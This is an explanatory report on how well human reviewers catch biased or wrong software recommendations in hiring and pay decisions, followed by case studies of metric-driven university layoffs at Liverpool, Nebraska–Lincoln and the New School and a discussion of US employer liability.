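Bias was hard for reviewers to notice in the experiment because the four main candidates were about equally good, so following the software's advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. The bias appeared only across many shortlists. A dean choosing between two equally strong associate deans could likewise approve a biased recommendation every year without ever approving an unreasonable one. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject plainly bad advice.

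### Professionals who distrusted the software

Professionals in Europe were far less likely to follow the software, but their decisions were not fairer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to each choose between applicants in 12 pairs.

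The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for the researchers. In the hiring version, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of numbers as they could, and a human resources professional earned more by picking an applicant who had added up more sets. One group of professionals decided alone. Another had advice from a "generic" machine-learning model whose inputs included gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" model that left both out. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

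Professionals deciding alone favored women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, which strongly favored men, the professionals discriminated against women. They followed the generic model as readily as the fair one.

Yet participants didn't follow either model very often. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when choosing at random would give 50%. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

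Reviewers can ignore most of the software's advice and still pass on its bias, because small influences in the same direction add up. If a model biased toward men changes 5% of choices in their favor, 50 of every 1,000 jobs go to a different person. Each reviewer could still truthfully report having disagreed with the software many times.

The professionals' own preferences affected their choices too, by about the same amount with or without AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

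### Two experiments about teachers

A more recent experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), used errors that reviewers could see. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student exercise supposedly marked 5 out of 10, and randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI grader. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. It was 8 for half the teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for the rest, making it too lenient. The researchers then asked the teachers what mark the exercise deserved.

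When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.6 points away. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

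The AI label had a modest effect compared with the error that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points off, so the average teacher removed only about half of an error that could be seen from the page in front of them. Beyond the main finding about AI, these results suggest that people are poor at correcting a figure someone else has already written down.

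If supervisors behave like these teachers, they will correct an employee's too-low rating less when it comes from software than when it comes from a human colleague. Under a merit matrix like Middlebury's, that mistake could cost the employee more than half of a year's raise.

The AI label had a significant effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among their older, less educated or less confident colleagues. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the estimates overlap. Even so, the results give some reason not to assume that the most technically confident person in the office will be the best reviewer.

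*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an earlier Dutch experiment that was closer to an employment decision and had a different result. The researchers asked 605 people which schoolteacher's contract should not be renewed. Participants saw performance predictions that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some believed an algorithm had made the predictions, and others believed human experts had. The two groups followed the predictions to a similar extent, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

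A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or from experts made no significant difference.

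When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither effect. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, a reviewer's vigilance may depend on recent news as much as on training or job title, and could fade once the news coverage does.

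### Why the findings conflict

Suppose software recommends no raise for a professor who had an excellent year. A dean shows automation bias if he approves the recommendation despite having her publication list on his desk. He shows selective adherence if he approves it because he already thought little of her, and would have questioned the same advice about a friend. He shows algorithm aversion if he rejects the software's advice about everyone, even after an audit has shown that it is more accurate than he is.

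The same dean could do all three in one afternoon, and an average across many decisions can hide them. If he accepts bad advice about people he dislikes and rejects good advice about people he likes, his overall rate of agreement with the software may look sensible.

The experiments disagree partly because they compared different things. Wilson's team compared biased advice with balanced advice or none, and found a large effect. The Dutch researchers compared an algorithm with human experts, and found no difference. Both results can be true if people follow advice from any source that seems competent. The comparison with no advice is more relevant to a university whose deans used to set raises unaided, while the comparison with experts is more relevant to a board that is replacing a pay consultant with software.

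Whether reviewers catch mistakes also depends on the task. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a drug-prescribing experiment in which a false warning that a medicine was unsuitable increased prescribing errors by 56.9%. The paper contrasts this with research on criminal justice, where automation bias has been weaker and less consistent. In one experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and could revise their own, but most didn't. The researchers had told them that the program was right only 68% of the time, which probably made them more skeptical.

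Selective adherence appears in criminal justice too. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people followed an algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk.

Whether reviewers correct mistakes also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions attributed to an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favorable view of AI also corrected fewer. A personnel system would add such extra work if it let reviewers approve a recommended raise with one click but required a written justification for any change.

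*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance, while having to answer to other people reduced it. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* describes conflicting results on time pressure.

Better software can make reviewers perform worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters when given higher-quality AI. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If a pay tool has been right for three years, reviewers may therefore be checking it least carefully when a new database causes it to make mistakes.

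### Green's case against relying on human review

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that promising human review can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a particular output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

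He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway, he says, makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and senior officials blame the low-level employee who approved the output.

A department chair could be blamed for the mistakes of software that the chair did not help choose and cannot inspect. Suppose the provost buys the software, the vendor's contract states that it only offers recommendations, and the chair has a week to approve 60 of them. If an employee complains, everyone else can point to the chair's signature.

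Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He doesn't want to let the algorithm decide alone. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) has since made a similar point in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), warning that adding a person does not in itself ensure better results and should not be a way to "deflect accountability" for a system's decisions.

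The best evidence against Green's first step comes from a real workplace rather than a laboratory. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a child-welfare hotline in the United States where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the caller, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the family, whereas Wilson's participants had only the résumés and the recommendation.

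This suggests that human review works better when reviewers have evidence the software lacks. A dean often knows things about a professor that never reach the personnel system, such as the professor's role in rescuing a failing degree program. This advantage disappears if the dean reviews only the software's summary.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A workshop report from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and public values, lists others, including giving reasons for a decision, treating people with dignity, usefully slowing the process and having someone who is legally or morally responsible. An employee losing their job may reasonably want to hear it from a person who can explain why, even if that person is no more accurate than the program.

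This reply has merit, but it doesn't show that human reviewers catch the software's mistakes. A university that keeps a dean involved for dignity or explanation shouldn't present the dean as a safeguard against error. Among the roles people may play, the same workshop report also lists "signalling" that regulatory work has taken place, which is close to what Green fears.

How well people decide without software also matters. Wilson's participants treated the racial groups equally when they had no advice, so in that experiment the software introduced the bias. The European professionals discriminated without software, and the fair model reduced that discrimination. Both results are consistent with Green's conclusion that an institution should test the whole arrangement before adopting it. But his claim that reviewers generally can't do the job is too broad for cases like the hotline.

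### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 adults from Spain, who judged whether defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed toward the same verdict. The supposed AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Participants who saw the wrong assessment before judging the case were less accurate than those who judged first.

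Two earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues describe also support having people make their own judgment before they see the software's. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Accuracy was highest among those who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then made another. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better and followed it less, though judging first didn't eliminate the bias toward the AI's advice.

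In most real systems, the software shows its assessment first, and a person then confirms or changes it. Reversing this order would be easy. A dean could enter a proposed raise and a sentence of reasons before the recommended figure appears, and the system could keep both. The record would show how often the dean changed their mind after seeing the recommendation.

Explanations have been less effective. In the European experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Users of the generic model could see a plus sign beside "male" and a minus sign beside "female", but the model still made them more likely to discriminate.

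More specific explanations may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer. A pay system could show a dean that its recommendations have been lower for women than for men with the same ratings, which the dean could not see from any single file.

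Researchers have tested short warnings and exercises more often than full training courses. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received a warning later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who received none. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong. Noticing that the AI makes errors is also easier than finding an error in a particular file.

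Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they linked race with social status, before screening résumés. Employers sometimes use such tests in bias training. Taking the test beforehand appeared to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13%. None of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the result needs further testing before it justifies buying a training course.

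A second reviewer is a popular safeguard, but none of these experiments tested it directly. In the Greek results, teachers left about half of a colleague's obvious error in place, which suggests that a second dean who sees the first one's figure may do the same. Two reviewers who decide separately and then compare answers would be a better check, although both could still share the university's habits and prejudices.

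It also matters which decisions get a second review. If only overrides need a supervisor's signature, agreeing with the software is easier than disagreeing. When the second reviewer instead checks a random sample of all decisions, someone who accepts a bad recommendation may also be caught.

Audits of how often reviewers override software are easy to run, but their results can be misread. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it classified as high risk went on to reoffend, a figure the officials didn't see when they used the system. Their rate of agreement looks too high, but it doesn't prove on its own that they were careless, because most of the ratings they accepted may have been reasonable.

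An example shows what is missing. Suppose that software makes 1,000 pay recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and deans override 50:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Good recommendations overridden | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful deans | 45 | 5 | 45% |
| Careless deans | 5 | 45 | 5% |

The override rate is 5% in both rows, so to tell them apart, the university needs someone to decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the recommendation or the dean's answer. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend monitoring overrides for bias, because reviewers sometimes reject fair advice to favor people they prefer. Their study supports the need for such audits but didn't test whether audits improve decisions.

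### Deans and boards

Unlike an online participant, a dean deciding on a colleague knows the person, has to work with them afterward and may have to defend the decision to a grievance panel. That knowledge could expose a wrong recommendation, as it did at the hotline, and having to answer to others reduces automation bias. But the dean may also have old grudges and favorites. Selective adherence is therefore at least as plausible a danger as blind obedience, and it is harder to detect because the dean can cite the software's figure as an independent reason for a decision already made.

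In pay decisions, a reviewer can also correct the software's mistake only partway. If an employee deserves a 4% raise and the software proposes 2%, a dean who settles on 3% will feel, with some justification, that human judgment prevailed, but the employee still loses a quarter of the raise. The Greek marks are the closest evidence on this, since *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that most research on automation bias in healthcare has examined yes-or-no choices rather than judgments on a scale.

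Many personnel decisions also have no correct answer that an investigator could use to prove the software misled someone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this problem in European law and concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias. A provost's choice of the next dean can't be checked the way the Greek researchers could check a teacher's mark, by subtracting it from 8. The best available evidence may be an initial judgment that the provost wrote down before seeing the software's advice.

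The experiments apply even less directly to boards, because all of them measured individuals. A group of trustees might catch an error that one person would miss, or everyone might assume that the compensation committee had checked the figure. No published experiment is known to have tested a governing board, a real severance offer or a succession plan. These experiments also did not follow reviewers who use the same tool for years, or who can raise objections with a language model and get replies.

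A university could fill part of this gap by running its own test before buying any software. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine on the European law, calls for compulsory tests of human oversight. A small version would need only some old, anonymized pay cases, with errors planted in a few of the recommendations. Half the deans would see the software's figure first, and the other half would see it only after recording their own. The university would then count how many planted errors each group let through.

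## What happened when institutions chose whom to cut by scores and data?

The University of Liverpool used research income and citation measures to choose which academics to lay off in 2021. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln scored its departments in 2025 before closing four of them, and the New School in New York cited course data when it laid off professors in 2026. The disputes were about performance metrics and about data that the affected people could not see or check. There is no proof that any of the three universities used AI to choose whom to cut, but these disputes are still the best public evidence of how a university defends selection by score and how its employees challenge it.

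### Liverpool: research income and citations

In January 2021, managers at the University of Liverpool, a public research university in England, announced that up to 47 academics in the Faculty of Health and Life Sciences could be made redundant (laid off). The academics' union, the University and College Union (UCU), called the method "rank and yank". According to UCU's *Outrage as University of Liverpool threatens health and life science jobs* (2021), the 47 would lose their jobs by May unless they took a voluntary severance package they had already turned down.

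The University of Liverpool's *Project SHAPE update* (2021) describes how managers selected staff in the restructuring of the same name. They first used each academic's research income over five years to identify people at risk of redundancy, leaving out anyone who worked a fifth of full time or less and anyone appointed or promoted after 2016. They then looked for reasons to take people off the list, such as strong citation figures, leadership work or membership of outside bodies. The university said it also allowed for parental leave, long illness and reduced hours.

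Four experts on research metrics had heard a more specific version. In a letter on the Leiden Manifesto (2021) website, named after principles they had helped write, they gave the income threshold as the 25th percentile of the Russell Group for professors and senior lecturers, and the 20th for lecturers. The Russell Group is an association of large British research universities. They gave the citation threshold as a Field-Weighted Citation Impact of 2, or twice as many citations as is typical in the field.

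The university denied that it had used weak citation figures to put anyone at risk. Both accounts could be true if academics needed a score of 2 to get off the list. In that case, a score of 1.5, which means 50% more citations than usual, would not have helped an academic with little grant income.

The experts warned that the citation score is unreliable for anyone with fewer than about 50 to 100 publications, which includes most individual researchers. Suppose that someone has 20 papers, of which 19 have exactly the typical number of citations and one has 25 times as many:

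(19 × 1 + 25) ÷ 20 = 2.2

That one paper raises the researcher from an average score of 1 to a score above the threshold. The experts also objected that grants and citations cover only a small part of an academic's job. They had heard that nobody facing redundancy had known about the metrics beforehand or had a chance to correct the data.

Liverpool had signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, a pledge against misusing such metrics. The university replied that the declaration allows metrics and that its own use was responsible. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop pointed out on her blog, deevybee, that the university had recently advertised for a "Responsible Metrics Implementation Officer".

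Managers then dropped the citation measure, added qualitative assessments and changed the income benchmark, and the number at risk fell to 32. Centifanti, Flood and colleagues (2021) criticised the new benchmark in *The metrics are clearly weaponised against psychology*. They were Liverpool psychologists who had been on strike over the cuts, so they were not neutral. They reported that the university now compared each academic's grant income with the mean for a "cost centre", an accounting category. It had placed clinical psychology under clinical medicine, where the mean was five times as high as in psychology. Every psychologist on the original list remained at risk.

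This objection is serious whoever makes it, because the same research record could pass under one accounting code and fail under another. Using a mean can also set a threshold that most researchers miss. If nine researchers bring in £50,000 each and a tenth brings in £1 million, the mean is £145,000 and nine of the ten are below it. The union's own modeling suggested that more than half of Russell Group staff in comparable areas would miss Liverpool's thresholds.

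The student newspaper The Boar (2021) reported that Louise Kenny, the executive pro-vice-chancellor, told critics the aim was "increasing academic quality" rather than cutting costs. Yet the university also said in its update that the faculty's finances required urgent attention. Grant income is better evidence about money than about quality, so it suited the financial aim better than the academic one.

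### How the Liverpool dispute ended

The union relied more on industrial action than on statistics. UCU's *University of Liverpool staff vote to strike against job cuts* (2021) reports that 84% of voting members supported a strike. About 1,300 staff walked out for three weeks from late May, according to the BBC's *University of Liverpool staff call off strike action*. Members then refused to mark students' work. In a July update, UCU (2021) accused the university of withholding all pay from those taking part and of refusing outside mediation.

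At least 1,500 students did not receive their results on time, according to Times Higher Education's *Liverpool strikes off as compulsory redundancies averted* (2021). The union also asked academics around the world to boycott the university. After 24 days of strikes, only two people still faced compulsory redundancy, and on September 30 the university agreed to let both leave on voluntary terms.

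Workers' Liberty (2021), a socialist group that supported the strike, counted 26 jobs saved and 21 people who left with better severance than the university had first offered. The university described the ending as the union returning to a proposal managers had made in May.

The experts' criticism came before the revised criteria and may well have prompted them. But the remaining compulsory redundancies disappeared during months of strikes and boycotts, so we can't credit the statistical arguments alone. Managers chose both sets of measures. The public record does not show who personally approved the list, and no manager is known to have faced a penalty over it.

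### Nebraska–Lincoln: scoring whole departments

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln (UNL), a public university, scored departments rather than individuals, but closing a department can end the job of everyone in it. UNL's *Balancing Our Budget* describes a $27.5 million reduction, with about $21 million to close a deficit and $6.5 million in further "proactive" cuts. In September 2025, Chancellor Rodney Bennett proposed eliminating six academic programs as part of this reduction.

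The university's executive leadership team proposed the metrics, and its own data analysts calculated them. The teaching metrics included credit hours taught, number of majors, recent growth, student retention, and tuition compared with the teaching budget. The research metrics included federal research spending, prestigious awards, books, citations, outside grants, and growth in those grants. They also included the Scholarly Research Index, a productivity score from a vendor called Academic Analytics.

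Credit hours and book counts are in different units, so the analysts converted each measure to a z-score:

z = (department's value − average of all departments) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the departments' values are spread. A z-score of −1 means a department is one standard deviation below the campus average.

In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Message from the Chancellor*, Bennett wrote that programs below the university's performance standards went through a second review, which considered public service, the university's mission and the state's need for workers. He wrote that all six programs had fallen below state standards, university expectations or both, in teaching and in research.

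### The statisticians check the numbers

Statistics was one of the six programs, and its professors examined the analysis that put their jobs at risk. "I would fail my students for an analysis like this," Susan VanderPlas said in the Flatwater Free Press article *As UNL proposes steep budget cuts, statistics faculty ask leadership to check*.

The department's critique, *Problems with the Analysis of Research and Teaching Data*, lists errors in the records. The Academic Analytics data listed 12 of 1,275 faculty as having earned their degrees in 1900. The analysis left out one statistician because human resources had recorded that person's duties incorrectly. In Educational Administration, another program on the list, Sarah Zuckerman found that the vendor had captured 7% of her national conference presentations and about 17% of her citations.

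A few wrong degree dates would probably not change a large department's rank. Missing publications could matter much more in Educational Administration, which had only ten faculty members.

The more fundamental objection was to comparing different disciplines. Suppose that a statistics department wins $40,000 in grants per professor, while statistics departments elsewhere average $30,000. If the average across its own campus is $80,000, with a standard deviation of $40,000, its z-score is:

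(40,000 − 80,000) ÷ 40,000 = −1

The department outperforms its peers but still looks weak next to physics and engineering, where researchers win larger grants to buy the expensive equipment they need. Academic Analytics adjusts its index for discipline, but UNL then used the index to compare departments in different disciplines.

The statisticians also found that the research score counted awards, books and citations twice, once within the vendor's index and again as separate measures that UNL added. This in effect gave those achievements extra weight in the average, although the university maintained that it had not weighted the metrics.

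One of the department's arguments is less convincing. UNL divided each department's growth in grants by the growth of the whole university. The statisticians argued that the university's growth could be close to zero, which would make the ratio meaningless and distort every average that included it. But every department's ratio has the same divisor, so converting the ratios to z-scores cancels it out. If the analysts followed the method the department describes, a small positive total would do no harm, but a negative one would reverse the order and give growing departments the lowest scores. Growth is also an erratic measure for a small department, where one large grant can cause most of it.

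The critique puts five of the six threatened programs among the ten smallest departments on campus, but its own table shows four. Four of six is still striking, and it could mean either that the metrics penalized small departments or that administrators preferred to close them.

### Who could check the scores

UNL gave each department its own results but did not release the full data. A z-score depends on every other department's figures, so no department could verify its score from its own records. The Faculty Senate asked for the complete metrics and methods in September, and the administration refused. Schoolteachers in Houston had earlier sued over performance scores they could not check.

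Mark Button, the executive vice chancellor, told the Flatwater Free Press that some of the information was proprietary and best kept inside the institution. He and a colleague had already told the UNL Academic Planning Committee that they worried about the rankings' sensitivity and "potential misuse" (*September 17, 2025 Minutes*, 2025).

The same minutes record the only known link to AI in the Nebraska case, a committee member's proposal to use Microsoft Copilot to sort and summarize public comments. The proposal had nothing to do with the scores, and it isn't known whether the committee acted on it.

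The administration defended its method by saying that its analysts had confirmed z-scores were appropriate, and Button trusted their expertise. It also said that leaders had consulted deans since March and department heads since May, and had changed the metrics in response. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Expanded Timeline for Budget Reduction Process* lists many of these meetings, but it shows that the planning committee received the detailed program analysis on August 20, the same day Bennett gave the committee his plan.

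Button promised to work with faculty on errors in the vendor's data, but any corrections would come too late for that year's cuts. Christopher Bilder, another statistics professor, suggested that the university bring in outside statisticians if it did not believe its own. Academic Analytics would not comment on UNL, but it warns in its guidelines against using the database to punish faculty or take resources from them. The faculty contract at Rutgers University includes terms about such data.

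### The committee's advice and the regents' vote

The Academic Planning Committee includes faculty, staff, students, deans and vice chancellors, and its role is advisory. In the UNL Academic Planning Committee's *Recommendations on Proposed Budget Reductions* (2025), it told Bennett that nobody had been able to "fully validate the metrics". It also criticized them for leaving out outreach across the state, a central duty of a land-grant university. The committee could not tell whether better metrics would have produced a different list, and it considered that uncertainty a problem in itself for a decision of this size. It asked for a delay and voted on each program:

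| Program | Committee votes for and against elimination | Planned saving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community and Regional Planning | 2–19 | $475,000 | Kept |
| Landscape Architecture | 2–19 | $225,000 | Kept |
| Statistics | 8–13 | $1.75 million | Eliminated |
| Earth and Atmospheric Sciences | 9–11, one abstention | $1.85 million | Eliminated |
| Educational Administration | 11–10 | $1.69 million | Eliminated |
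| Textiles, Merchandising and Fashion Design | 12–9 | $1.45 million | Eliminated |

The savings figures come from Nebraska Examiner reports that the North Platte Post (2025) republished. In one, Wendling (2025) explains that the first two programs survived because the College of Architecture found the same savings another way. Bennett did not recalculate their scores.

The Board of Regents voted on December 5, after more than five hours of public comment. Nebraska Public Media's *Regents vote to eliminate four programs at UNL* (2025) reports that a motion to delay failed on a 4–4 tie. All eight regents then voted to close Educational Administration, and seven voted to close each of the other three programs. Regent Tim Clare said that the programs had value but the university had to remain financially sustainable.

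Jeffrey Gold, the president of the Nebraska system, later said that the planning committee had supported two of the four closures. That is correct, but every member who voted to close the textiles program also hoped it could continue elsewhere in the university.

Nebraska has the clearest public record of who made the final decision, because the regents voted in public. The people who designed and calculated the scores were less visible to the public. Forty-one faculty members filed a grievance in June 2026 about the metrics and the process, and it named nine administrators, according to Nebraska Public Media's *UNL faculty members in eliminated departments file grievance with academic committee* (2026). The outcome of the grievance is not publicly known.

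In September 2026, Todd Wolfson, president of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), also urged the Association of American Universities not to readmit UNL, which that group of leading research universities had expelled in 2011. In his letter, he objected to "evaluative tools inappropriate for personnel actions of this kind" (Moody, 2026, *AAUP Urges AAU to Reject Nebraska*). The university replied that it had followed established processes. It says at least 51 professors lost their jobs, while the AAUP counts 58.

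### The chancellor's exit payment

Bennett left on January 12, 2026, nearly six months before his contract was due to end. The Faculty Senate had voted no confidence in him in November, by 60 to 14 according to KLKN's *UNL AAUP condemns $1.1 million payout to Chancellor Rodney Bennett*. His resignation agreement gave him a single payment of more than $1.1 million, and KLIN, a local radio station, reported that the regents had approved it.

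Negotiation and contract terms, rather than a performance score, determined this payment. Inside Higher Ed's *Nebraska Chancellor’s Hasty Exit Raises Questions* (2026) reports that, according to system officials, it covered unpaid leave, deferred income, health benefits and the rest of the chancellor's contract. The EduLedger's *UNL Chancellor Exits With $1.1 Million Payout After Slashing Education Programs* gives his salary as $732,000 a year. At that rate, the remaining five and a half months would have come to about $340,000, so other items must have made up most of the $1.1 million.

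The AAUP's campus chapter argued that a university able to pay this much could not claim to have no money for academic programs. Gold answered that the payment came from private funds, not from tuition or state appropriations. The money would have done little to fund the programs anyway, because it was a single payment and was smaller than the planned saving from the textiles program alone, the cheapest of the four that closed.

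The payment matters more for accountability, because professors lost their jobs after a calculation they could not repeat, while the chancellor who proposed the cuts could negotiate the terms of his own departure. Local media had to use records requests to get the agreement, according to Higher Ed Dive. The agreement also bars Gold and the regents from making negative statements about Bennett, so, in Bovens's terms, some of the people best placed to judge his conduct cannot criticize it in public. Gold praised Bennett's work and called his early exit "mutually discussed," though it may look like a consequence of the cuts.

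### The New School: layoffs based on course data

The New School, a private university, announced on June 4, 2026, that it would lay off 19 faculty members and 68 other staff. Its president, Joel Towers, cited a cumulative deficit of $160 million and a 20% fall in enrollment since 2021. The faculty senate had voted overwhelmingly in May to ask the university to disclose more about how it was choosing which professors to lay off, Higher Ed Dive reported.

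The provost, Richard Kessler, described the faculty layoffs as "data-driven". Wolfson responded in *AAUP Stands in Solidarity with New School Workers Amid Corporate Takeover*, accusing executives and consultants of deciding in private and then using "undisclosed 'data'" to justify the result.

Kessler said the decisions depended on the economics of courses and on which teaching the university needed, and that a "firewall" separated them from performance reviews. He had explained the reasoning to the faculty senate but would not discuss individual cases. He also pointed out that faculty members sat on budget and restructuring committees. The university had moved 30 full-time professors to other teaching posts instead of laying them off.

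The campus AAUP chapter agreed that performance had not been the reason. The dispute was therefore about how the university went from course data to a list of names. Suppose five professors can teach the same subjects and enrollment supports only three. The course figures show two professors too many, but not which two. Choosing them requires another rule, such as seniority, salary or the size of each person's recent classes, and each rule could produce different names.

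Privacy is a good reason to keep individuals' files confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold the rule for choosing whom to cut. A university can usually publish its measures, the years they cover and how it breaks ties without identifying anyone, although in a very small department colleagues might work out who came last. No such description of the New School's rule is publicly known.

The secrecy also makes other complaints hard to assess. The AAUP chapter said that many of those laid off were people of color and that the cuts fell disproportionately on the humanities and social sciences. Testing the first claim would require comparing the racial makeup of those laid off with that of everyone the university considered for layoff. Kessler noted that enrollment had fallen significantly in the liberal arts, which could explain the concentration of cuts in those fields.

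Faculty also challenged the financial case. An analysis by the university's economics department concluded that the university could have had a $7 million surplus in fiscal 2024, instead of a $30.2 million deficit, if spending on administration, professional services and facilities had grown only as fast as revenue. Kessler called that conclusion "completely ridiculous", citing the loss of students and rising healthcare costs. The economists could make their argument because they had figures for the whole university, whereas a laid-off professor who suspects a mistake in the course data has much less information.

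## Who is legally responsible for a harmful recommendation?

In the United States, the employer is usually liable for a discriminatory pay or layoff decision, even when a vendor's software influenced it. The vendor may also be liable, a question being litigated in *Mobley v. Workday*. The officers who approve such decisions seldom pay anything personally, though they can lose their positions or reputations.

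### One recommendation, from vendor to institution

Suppose a private university has to cut one job in its library and uses a vendor's software to rank the cataloguers by how many books they processed in the past year. One cataloguer processed 900 books in nine months, then spent three months on maternity leave. A colleague processed 1,080 in twelve months. The first cataloguer worked faster, at 100 books a month compared with 90, but the software ranks her last and she loses her job.

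Several people could have prevented this. The vendor shipped the product with its adjustment for leave turned off. The IT office installed it without checking. A human resources analyst ran the ranking and did not ask why a well-reviewed employee came last, and a vice president approved the result.

| | Legal liability | Internal or commercial consequences | Public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | To the university under the contract; to the employee only if a court treats it as the university's agent or another law applies | Loss of the contract | Possible, especially if other customers have the same problem |
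| Information technology office | Rarely personal | Discipline for ignoring a known fault | Unlikely |
| Human resources analyst | Rarely personal | Discipline for skipping a required check | Unlikely |
| Vice president | Usually none under discrimination law, but possible under leave law | Loss of authority or of the post | Likely, from staff and the press |
| University | The main defendant | The board can replace its leaders or change the process | Almost certain if the case becomes public |

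Most federal appeals courts have held that supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, or under the similar laws on age and disability. The Family and Medical Leave Act, however, counts some people who act for an employer as employers. In *Graziadio v. Culinary Institute of America* (2016), an appeals court held that a jury could find a private college's human resources director personally liable to a payroll administrator who lost her job in a dispute over leave.

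That act gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave and forbids employers to count that leave against them, so the cataloguer would have a good claim even if nobody had meant to harm her. Her claim would be weaker if the software had swapped her total with a colleague's, because an honest mistake unrelated to leave, race, sex or another protected characteristic is not discrimination. She would then have to rely on her contract, a union agreement or the university's own policies.

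Internal discipline also depends on what the university decided beforehand, because it can hardly punish the analyst for omitting a check it never assigned to anyone.

### Why buying a tool doesn't transfer the duty

Title VII makes employers responsible for the practices they use, whoever designed them. The Supreme Court applied this principle to retirement benefits in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). Arizona let its employees choose retirement plans from several private insurers, all of which paid women less each month than men who had contributed the same amount, because women live longer on average. Although the insurers had written the tables used to set these payments, the court held that the state had discriminated by offering the plans.

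Diana Spirt, a professor at Long Island University, won a similar case against the pension provider TIAA-CREF over the tables it used for college staff. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1982 that TIAA-CREF was so closely involved in the universities' pay arrangements that Title VII covered it as an employer too. The court largely reaffirmed its decision in 1984. Neither case involved AI, but both concerned an outside company's calculation of what employees would receive.

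### How a disparate impact claim works

Employees can sue over intentional discrimination, known as disparate treatment, or over disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Disparate impact suits software cases because the employee does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

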